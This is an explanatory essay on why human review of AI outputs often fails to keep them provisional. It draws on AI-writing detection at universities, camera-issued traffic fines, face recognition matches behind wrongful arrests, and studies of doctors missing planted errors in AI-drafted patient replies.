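# Keeping people in the loop so that AI outputs are not taken as final decisions

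## What it means for an AI output not to be final

Many AI systems produce outputs that a person should check before they take effect, such as a face match, a risk score or a draft reply to a patient. When a person must act before the output takes effect, the arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. That person is the reviewer. The person whom the output concerns is the affected person, who may never see the system. The arrangement exists because AI systems make mistakes, and a mistake does little harm while someone can still correct it. But in ordinary settings, an output can become a decision without anyone deliberately making it.

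When a university runs a student's essay through Turnitin's AI-writing detector, it gets back a percentage and a copy of the essay with suspect sentences highlighted. In *Using the AI Writing Report*, Turnitin warns instructors that the detector may misidentify human writing and that its result should not be the "sole basis" for action against a student. By Turnitin's own account, then, the score is a reason to look further, but Australian Catholic University sometimes treated it as more than that. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, described a paramedic student there whose essay came back with 84% of it highlighted. The university's case relied on that one report. When the student asked for more evidence, staff sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. The student produced dozens of pages in reply, and the accusation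 turned out to be wrong.

### Where an output hardens into a decision

Software produces an output, a reviewer looks at it, an institution acts, and the affected person hears about it. People can start treating the output as final at any of these stages, beginning with how the software words it. For example, a Turnitin score of 84% means that the detector classed 84% of the essay's prose as likely AI writing, but a lecturer could easily read it as the probability that the student cheated. According to the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, a passage counts towards the score only if the tool calculates that it is at least 98% likely to be AI-generated or AI-paraphrased. Turnitin found more false positives among low scores, so it shows an asterisk in place of any figure from 1% to 19%. From 20% upwards, the instructor sees an unqualified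 number and coloured text.

Time pressure also matters, because a reviewer can always save time by agreeing with the AI. When one student complained about delay, the Australian Catholic University's appeals team cited high volumes of referrals and too few staff. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) deliberately created similar pressure by giving computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

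The default, meaning whatever happens if nobody acts, is a less visible influence. While the university investigated a nursing student, Madeleine, her transcript read "results withheld", although nobody had yet found that she cheated. It took six months to clear her, and she believes the incomplete transcript contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. With traffic fines, the default is that the penalty stands if the recipient doesn't respond. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) describes a driver who was fined 439 euros after holding an ice pack to her cheek because she had lost a wisdom tooth. A camera system mistook the ice pack for a phone, and she had to request the photograph and contest the fine to get rid of it.

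Human-in-the-loop review also differs from looser forms of oversight in what happens by default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from a person on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. If the person in the loop fails to act, no decision takes effect, whereas every decision takes effect if the person on the loop fails to act.

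The last place is the notice to the affected person. The Dutch collection agency's letter stated as fact that the driver had been holding an "electronic mobile device". In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the police say that the software for MONOcam, one of their phone-detecting cameras, stores "possible" violations on a laptop. An employee then approves or rejects each one, and the fine reaches the driver's home later. By then the word "possible" is gone, which is reasonable if the employee looked properly. In an earlier MONOcam case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the driver was fined for scratching his head with an empty hand. An officer would have had to approve that picture too, and the driver's appeal could take up to 26 weeks.

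### Two audiences, and two kinds of finality

So two people need to understand that an output is provisional, and they need different things. The reviewer needs to know how the system goes wrong, and needs something to look at besides the output. The affected person needs to know that the matter is still open, what the evidence is and how to answer it. Telling one does nothing for the other. A careful lecturer cannot help a student who takes the first email for a verdict and gives up, and a well-informed student gets nowhere with a lecturer who regards the score as proof. (With a chatbot the user is often both people at once.)

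Madeleine received an email from a generic university address headed "Academic Integrity Concern", and further emails told her to explain in writing why this might have happened. The University of Melbourne, by contrast, tells its students that a high score from the same detector is a prompt for further investigation, that a request to discuss the essay is not an allegation, and that the report alone is not enough evidence for one. Guidance like this is easy to publish, but staff may not follow it.

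An AI output is final on paper if the rules let it take effect without a further decision by a person, and final in practice if the outcome almost always follows it, whatever the rules say. Data protection law draws a related distinction between solely automated decisions and those with meaningful human involvement. At Australian Catholic University, the output of the AI detector was not final on paper. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the university dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the sole evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicated that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be true if cases were dismissed only once they reached an investigator, after students had spent weeks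 under accusation. The university announced in *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) that it would switch off the detector from 17 March that year.

Traffic cameras in Queensland, Australia, look very different on this measure. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), AI made 208.4 million assessments of possible phone and seatbelt offences in 2024 and passed 2.7 million of them to human reviewers at the company that runs the cameras. The state revenue office then reviewed possible offences again before issuing fines. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reported that this led to 114,000 fines, or roughly four for every hundred assessments the AI passed on, so a flag from these cameras is far from final. The other 98.7% of the AI's assessments, in which it flagged nothing, were final immediately.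 This hardly matters for traffic offences, because a driver who escapes a fine has no complaint, but it would matter a great deal if the software were clearing medical scans.

A high rate of agreement between a system's outputs and the final decisions does not by itself prove that review has failed. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99 times and a reviewer who never looks will agree all 100 times, so the two differ only on the output that is wrong.

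### Automation bias

People who review AI outputs can show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) distinguishes two resulting errors. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't point it out, and errors of commission when they follow the aid's recommendation even though better information contradicts it.

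Their experiment used 80 students and a simple flight simulation. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, gives the results. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none.

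Retellings of this experiment tend to omit two details. First, the students did not think the aid was infallible. They had been warned that it made mistakes and believed the warning, but this did not help much. On average they estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, and they followed it even though its actual accuracy was higher, at about 94%. Second, the aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped on the 88 events that it got right. This benefit is part of why automation bias is so hard to reduce.

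These were students at a desk, but trained people can behave the same way. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They wrote afterwards that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the best single summary of the current evidence. It reports automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since early 2025. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Making users think slowly and deliberately can counteract the bias. This is the idea behind cognitive forcing, which may require reviewers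 to record their own judgement first. The report also stresses how little access researchers have to data on real use, so most of what we know comes from experiments.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. This should worry anyone who designs a review screen, because accepting an output nearly always takes one click and rejecting it nearly always opens a form. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference. People sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

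### The arithmetic of review

How much good does a reviewer do? Three quantities settle it. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. Let *f* be the wrongful override rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers replace with something wrong. After review, two kinds of error remain: AI errors that the reviewers missed, and errors that the reviewers introduced. The final error rate is therefore

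$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review lowers it only if the errors it removes, *ec*, exceed the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. The two are equal when *e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*).

Suppose that reviewers catch 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly override 3% of correct ones. These figures are invented. For 1,000 outputs they give:

| Errors by the AI | Errors that reviewers miss | Errors that reviewers add | Errors after review |
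|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| 70 | 42 | about 28 | about 70 |
| 20 | 12 | about 29 | about 41 |

Review modestly reduces mistakes when the outputs contain 100 errors, but the same reviewers, working equally well, double the number of mistakes when there are only 20. Below the break-even error rate of about 7%, an organisation would get more accurate results by leaving the outputs alone.

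The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch, but a reviewer can notice a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a paper about overriding the majority answer of AI models, uses the same method of counting and puts these cases in a separate category because they don't change accuracy. If the reviewers above corrected only three in four of the errors they noticed, the first row would end at 97 instead of 87, and the break-even point would rise to about 9%.

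It also assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same as the AI improves, which is probably too optimistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) revives an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. If so, *c* falls as *e* falls. Reviewers may also override less, which lowers *f*. If they approve everything, both rates are zero, and the review adds a person's name to the result without changing it.

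Letting people override an AI can make decisions less accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, every override of a wrong output corrected it. Even if participants made no such corrections, they must have overturned more than 15% of the model's correct judgements to end up at 76%. People are poor at spotting lies, so this is close to a worst case. The same paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams tended to gain where people were already better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better.

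*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as signal detection, the problem of using cues to tell a real signal from noise. In those terms, a more suspicious reviewer generally raises *c* and *f* together. To raise *c* alone, the reviewer needs better cues, so making reviewers more or less suspicious is not enough. The staff who sent the paramedic student a clean copy of the essay had no cue except the score. Diligence could not have made up for that, but earlier drafts of the essay might have.

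The formula also counts all errors equally, so a false accusation adds as much to the total as a missed case of cheating, though a university might sensibly accept several missed cases to avoid one false accusation. It also leaves out the person affected by the decision, who can catch mistakes after the reviewer. Each of the 87 errors in the first row may affect someone, and that person often knows something that isn't in the file, such as having had a wisdom tooth out the day before.

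## Face recognition matches that police are told are only leads

Police departments that use face recognition commonly tell officers to treat a result as a lead, meaning a reason to look into someone, and not as an identification. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and in St. Louis each arrested the wrong man despite such a policy. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from its lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, quotes the Jacksonville Beach policy, which calls results "strictly investigative leads". The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the St. Louis policy describes results as "nonscientific" and says officers should not use them as "the sole basis for any decision", which is very close to what Turnitin tells lecturers.

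### What a search returns

An investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which often comes from a surveillance camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of known people in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots and driving licence photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software returns the highest-scoring faces as a ranked list of candidates, which can run to dozens or even hundreds. At most one of these people is the culprit, who may be a long way down the list. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong.

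A "93% match" measures how close two templates are, on a scale the software's maker chose. Some products score out of 1,000 instead. The probability that the two pictures show the same person also depends on things the score leaves out, above all how many faces the software searched and whether the culprit's was among them.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a gallery holds 10 million faces and that the false match rate is 1 in 100,000, meaning that one comparison in 100,000 between two different people scores high enough to count as a match. On average, a search will then return

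$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100$$

false candidates. The same error rate would be very good for unlocking a phone, where the software makes a single comparison. Now make the software a hundred times stricter, so that the average search returns only one false candidate. If the culprit is in the gallery half the time, and the software always finds him when he is, 100 searches will return 50 right candidates and 100 wrong ones. A candidate is still right only one time in three. That is an excellent lead, and nowhere near enough for an arrest.

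Real systems could do better or worse than this. A candidate at the top of the list is more likely to be the right person than one near the bottom, and the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that nobody has independently tested its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing one face from a list. Real galleries can also be larger than the invented one. FACES, a system the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

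### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon is a commercial crabber who lives in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach. He is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, its lead investigator Scott O'Connell, the Jacksonville sheriff, and James Walters, one of the sheriff's sergeants. The following account is the ACLU's, given on Dillon's behalf, and its claims about the officers' conduct are allegations.

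Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the security footage and photographed the screen with his phone. The man's face in the photos is partly in shadow and turned at an angle. The restaurant's manager later told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, though she was too busy that night to hear everything he said to the girl.

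O'Connell sent images of the man to nearby police agencies. On 15 December, Walters replied by email that he had run them through a face recognition program. O'Connell wrote in his notes that they "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU believes that Walters used the phone pictures of the screen or equally poor images. It also believes that he did not warn in his email that the result was only a lead, or say how many other candidates the software had returned. The complaint does not identify the software.

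That afternoon O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a skin cancer scar running from his hairline down to his nose. Dillon recalls O'Connell replying that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was "convinced it was you". Dillon then phoned the Jacksonville Beach police to ask about the call, and the person who answered said it sounded like a scam.

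In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed the girl any photographs. O'Connell asked for licence plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The man seems to have ordered his food through a mobile app, which would have tied the order to a phone number, an email address or a payment method, but the ACLU believes the police never asked McDonald's for the record. The file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July O'Connell applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day.

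| What O'Connell knew, according to the ACLU | What his application told the judge |
|---|---|
| The images were poor photographs of a screen | The photos gave a "93% match on facial features" |
| The manager had been busy and missed much of the incident | She gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
| The police had chosen Dillon for the lineup because of the match | She picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters" |
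| The suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon lived 300 miles away | Nothing |
| Plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county | Nothing |
| Dillon denied it and described a scar on his face | Nothing |
| His department's policy treats results only as leads | Nothing |

Some of these omissions matter more than others. The plate records prove little, since a camera can miss a car and a man can travel in someone else's. A guilty man might also deny everything. But a person is unlikely to be a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from home, and an officer could have checked for the scar by comparing Dillon with the footage.

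A deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him at home on 26 August 2024. Dillon's wife said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville," the deputy replied. Dillon spent the night in custody and borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, but clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year.

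The agencies' public statements do not defend arresting someone on a match alone, but they differ about who was responsible. The Jacksonville Beach police said they send all warrant requests to the state attorney's office, and that whether to go ahead is "solely their decision". The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, the standard of evidence US law requires for an arrest. *Man sues law enforcement* (Hipos and Yu, 2026) reports that both agencies said they were unable to comment on the lawsuit.

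The Pinellas sheriff's office, a defendant in the first version of the lawsuit but not the amended one, gave the fullest reply. It told Hipos and Yu that the claim it had failed to train officers was "patently false", that its training describes the system as "an investigative tool only", and that results "are never 'matches'". It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause "solely" because Dillon's photograph had come up, and that liability rests with any officer who does that. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* adds that the sheriff's office, which called the affair "a people problem", had an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they used the system.

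This description of what went wrong is reasonable, but it is also convenient for an agency that supplies face recognition to hundreds of police departments. If the complaint is accurate, at least four people could have stopped the match from leading to an arrest: the sergeant, the investigator, a prosecutor and the judge. Only the sergeant could see the list of candidates. The investigator received one name and a percentage, and the judge received the same percentage without most of the contrary evidence. Adding reviewers helps little when each sees only what the previous one passes on.

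The word "solely" is also a problem, because O'Connell did not rely solely on the software. He also had a witness who was completely sure. Under the Jacksonville Beach policy, he was supposed to act on "the agency's own identity determination", and the ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably treat a photo lineup as that determination.

### Why a lineup repeats the match

In a photo lineup, police place the suspect's picture among pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers, and ask the witness to choose. This works because an innocent suspect should be no more likely than a filler to stand out to the witness. A suspect found through face recognition breaks this condition. The software selected him, out of perhaps millions of people, for looking like the culprit. The police then chose the fillers for looking like him, so they will usually resemble the culprit less than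 he does. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness error, told The Washington Post that this may in effect trick the witness, saying, "Of course they're going to pick him."

A witness's identification of a suspect in a photo lineup is weaker evidence of guilt when an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time when his picture is in the lineup. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, a witness who always picks someone will pick him one time in six. A pick is then nearly five times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. But if the innocent suspect is a close lookalike, the witness might pick him 70% of the time, which would make a pick only 1.14 times as likely if the suspect is guilty.

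Take the candidate from the earlier example, who had a one in three chance of being the right man. His odds of guilt are 1 to 2, and the lineup multiplies them:

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{0.80}{1/6} = 2.4 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{0.80}{0.70} \approx 0.57$$

With an ordinary suspect, the identification would raise the probability of guilt from 33% to about 71%, but with a lookalike, only to about 36%, so the police would learn almost nothing from the lineup. These numbers are also invented, but the problem does not depend on them. The software and the witness are responding to the same resemblance, so if it misleads one, it will probably mislead the other. The identification will look like a second piece of evidence even if the witness is honest and the officer follows every rule for running a lineup.

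Officers don't always follow the rules. The St. Louis case began with a blurred video of an attack on a security guard. A hood and a surgical mask covered much of one attacker's face. Software suggested several people, including Christopher Gatlin, and officers showed the victim a photo lineup that included him. The victim had a brain injury and remembered very little. According to The Washington Post, he discarded Gatlin's photo and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged the victim to imagine the men in stocking caps, and he switched to Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release, before a judge watched the recording of the lineup and threw out the identification. The lead detective agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify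 a suspect.

When there is no witness, officers sometimes compare the two faces themselves, which has the same weakness. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates as the suspect in a watch theft. She later explained under oath how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched those of the man in the video. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated tasks of this kind. Comparing the pictures more closely can't settle whether they show the same person, because the software selects candidates for their resemblance.

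### How many cases there are

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) names fourteen people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. In at least seven of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup that police built around the match. By July 2026 the ACLU's count had reached fifteen with the addition of Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office arrested over a car theft. The complaint says that he was at work 400 miles away at the time, that the office described his result as an "85% match", and that its only further step was to show the victim a lineup. He spent nearly three months in jail. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) has since reported another wrongful arrest by the same sheriff's officers.

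Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number at nine or more as of March 2026. The lists also differ in what they include. The Washington Post counted Jason Vernau, whom Miami police held for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the video, but a bank investigator had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. A correct match can therefore still lead police to the wrong person, which is one more reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

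These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because most departments don't have to report that they use face recognition and nobody knows the total number of searches or arrests. The counts may also miss innocent people who plead guilty. The Washington Post's investigation is more useful because it examined how police handle matches in general. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Only 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. Fifteen of those 23, in 12 states, had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. This was not a random sample, and departments that keep good records may be unusual in other ways. Still, the figures suggest that the officer in the Jacksonville Beach case was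 not the only one ignoring the rule.

The warning that a match is only a lead can also get lost when the result is passed on. Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler traced her arrest to a mailing list for police and private investigators, where somebody ran the suspect's picture through face recognition and sent back her name. A bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. In Louisiana, a sheriff's office obtained warrants against Randal Quran Reid, who had never been to the state. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the sworn statements behind the warrants cited "a credible source" and did not mention face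 recognition. A judge reading such a statement cannot know that the warning applies.

### Mobile Fortify and the "definitive" match

All of these departments accepted, at least on paper, that someone has to check a result. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) appears to take a different view of Mobile Fortify. Its officers use this phone app to photograph a person's face and search government records for a name and immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may disregard evidence of US citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen. Thompson was reporting what officials said, not quoting a written policy.

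404 Media later reported court testimony about a woman whom immigration officers had detained and scanned twice. The app returned a different name each time, and both were wrong. The mismatch exposed the problem, but an officer who had stopped after the first scan would have had a wrong name and nothing in the app to cast doubt on it.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended Mobile Fortify as lawful and said that it uses a deliberately high matching threshold. A high threshold reduces false matches, as with the stricter software above, but it doesn't help an officer recognise those that remain. A birth certificate is close to ideal for that, because it doesn't depend on anyone's appearance. If Thompson's account is right, ICE lets its officers set aside the evidence most likely to reveal a mistake.

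### Requiring a second source

Labeling a match as only a lead doesn't show officers what to do next. The ACLU complains that the Jacksonville Beach policy never specified what evidence an officer needed before asking for a warrant, or what to tell the judge about the face recognition search. The obvious alternative is to require a second source of evidence.

Detroit adopted such a rule in June 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, the man the Michigan examiner had misidentified. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must gather independent evidence about a suspect identified by face recognition before seeking an arrest warrant. Yu and Wessler write that police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, and that Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. On the ACLU's account of the Dillon case, Detroit's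 rule would have blocked the warrant because the application contained little other evidence that Dillon was the man.

Courts may be moving towards a similar minimum. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint says that Florence, too, had a policy of treating results only as leads. The Washington Post had already found four arrests there without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor had replied that officers must be free to use common sense. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing,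 and the case has not gone to trial. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. An officer with a match and a confident witness will say that he has it, so Detroit's explicit exclusion of lineups is valuable.

A rule about evidence is much easier for other people to enforce than a label, because nobody can see whether an officer really thought of a match as a lead. A prosecutor or judge can check whether an application contains a phone record, a fingerprint or a payment that ties the suspect to the crime, and can send it back if it doesn't. This outside check matters because a sceptic could argue that an officer who ignores a label will ignore a rule as well, and that more rules won't solve the "people problem" if the Pinellas sheriff is right about it.

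Investigators can test whether evidence is independent by asking if it would probably look different were the suspect only a lookalike. A lineup fails this test, and so does an officer's own comparison of two photographs. The restaurant's order records would have passed. When police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019, DNA and fingerprint evidence from the scene pointed to somebody else.

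Face recognition can still be useful when police are required to have this kind of evidence. Federal investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and The Washington Post reports that they also collected phone location data and social media posts in an investigation that produced more than 1,200 convictions. A rule like Detroit's mainly hinders cases where the police have only a poor image and an unreliable witness. Some of the suspects in those cases will be guilty, and they will stay free unless the police find more evidence.

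A corroboration rule also doesn't stop an officer from leaving out evidence. O'Connell had requested the plate records as a second source, but they didn't support the match, and according to the ACLU he never mentioned them to the judge. Police would therefore also need to disclose any evidence they found in the suspect's favour, and that they had used face recognition. At the time of The Post's investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police to reveal the use of face recognition. A New Jersey bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants has passed a committee, according to ID Tech.

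There is little evidence that Detroit's rule works. Yu and Wessler's list includes three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement. That is encouraging, but such cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams went to jail in June 2021, and her story came out in April 2026. With a similar delay, a wrongful arrest in Detroit in 2025 might not become public until 2030.

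## AI drafts that doctors check before sending to patients

The doctor is the last person to check an AI-drafted message before it goes to a patient, whereas a detective with a face recognition match still needs a judge to approve a warrant. But the doctor is better placed than the detective to catch mistakes, with the patient's question on the screen, the medical record a click away, and years of training in recognizing bad advice. Human review should therefore be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else.

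Hospitals want these drafts because their doctors get too many messages. Nearly 90% of US health systems have an online portal where patients can message their care team. Message volume rose steeply during the pandemic and has stayed high, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of the system, which a Dutch university hospital tried in 2024. One language model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories, such as medications or test results. A second model, GPT-4, then wrote a reply using the patient's message, instructions for that category, and selected details from the medical record, such as allergies and future appointments. The clinician saw the message and the draft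 together and chose to start from the draft or from a blank page. No one could send a draft straight from that screen. In principle, the draft is never final in this kind of workflow, because the reply goes out under the clinician's own name and the patient gets no reply if the clinician does nothing.

### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to edit and "send" AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in the name of a medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that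 mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when the body has too little insulin and burns fat instead of sugar, which makes the blood acidic. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easy to mistake for a stomach virus, but it can kill a child who doesn't get to hospital quickly. The draft contained general advice about stomach viruses, and a parent who trusted it would probably have kept the child at home. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem.

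The doctors did little better on the other three. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts and that only one doctor fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

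At least 13 doctors missed each error, and at most nine sent each faulty draft without changes, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in.

Afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy, and 80% said they reduced mental workload. Smaller majorities considered them safe to use (75%), empathetic (75%) and accurate (70%). At least 14 of the 15 doctors who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient one of the errors.

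Only 20 doctors took part in the simulation, and five of them caught the ketoacidosis error, which is compatible with a true catch rate of anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The doctors all worked for one hospital system, and the four errors tested can't represent every mistake a language model makes. The doctors may have taken less care than usual because nobody could be harmed, or more because they knew that researchers would look at their edits. Because every doctor worked from drafts, the study can't show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing from scratch. Still, the results are very hard to reconcile with a catch rate that would reassure most patients, say 90%.

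### Live use and the Dartmouth study

In real clinics, doctors don't use most of the drafts. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, seven of them in live use. In the pilots that reported uptake, clinicians used no more than 20% of drafts on average, and in one pilot they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found low adoption and a near-universal need for edits. The Dutch doctors used drafts more often, starting from them in 58% of their 919 replies, but they kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording in only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total.

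The drafts also don't save much time. The Dutch doctors took a median of 153 seconds when they kept a good part of the draft and 157 when they wrote from scratch. At New York University, drafts saved about 20 seconds a message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but reviewing and editing them might cancel that out. Most of this evidence is getting old. All seven live studies in Hu and colleagues' review used GPT-4, and doctors would probably use more of the drafts that current models write.

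How much editing should a draft need? Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), a team at Dartmouth College, estimated this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A language model matched the two, sentence by sentence. Let *P* be the share of the draft that has a match in the clinician's reply, and *R* the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. The score is

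$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the researchers interpret it as the share of editing work that the draft saves. The best models scored 25% or 26%. That sounds poor, but when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 24%. Clinicians differ so much in what they write that a low score doesn't make a draft bad.

Dartmouth's July 2026 account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the messages themselves. It quotes the computer scientist Sarah Preum on the danger of doctors "playing AI janitor". However, nobody in the study edited a draft, and the account leaves the measurement of real editing time to future work.

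The Dartmouth team's findings on what the drafts contained matter more for safety. When three small models wrote drafts without special guidance, 2% of the drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. The drafts offered a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians. The models tended to give an answer when a doctor would first have asked for more information. For example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote in about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while a doctor asked whether she might be pregnant.

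### Why editing is not the same as catching errors

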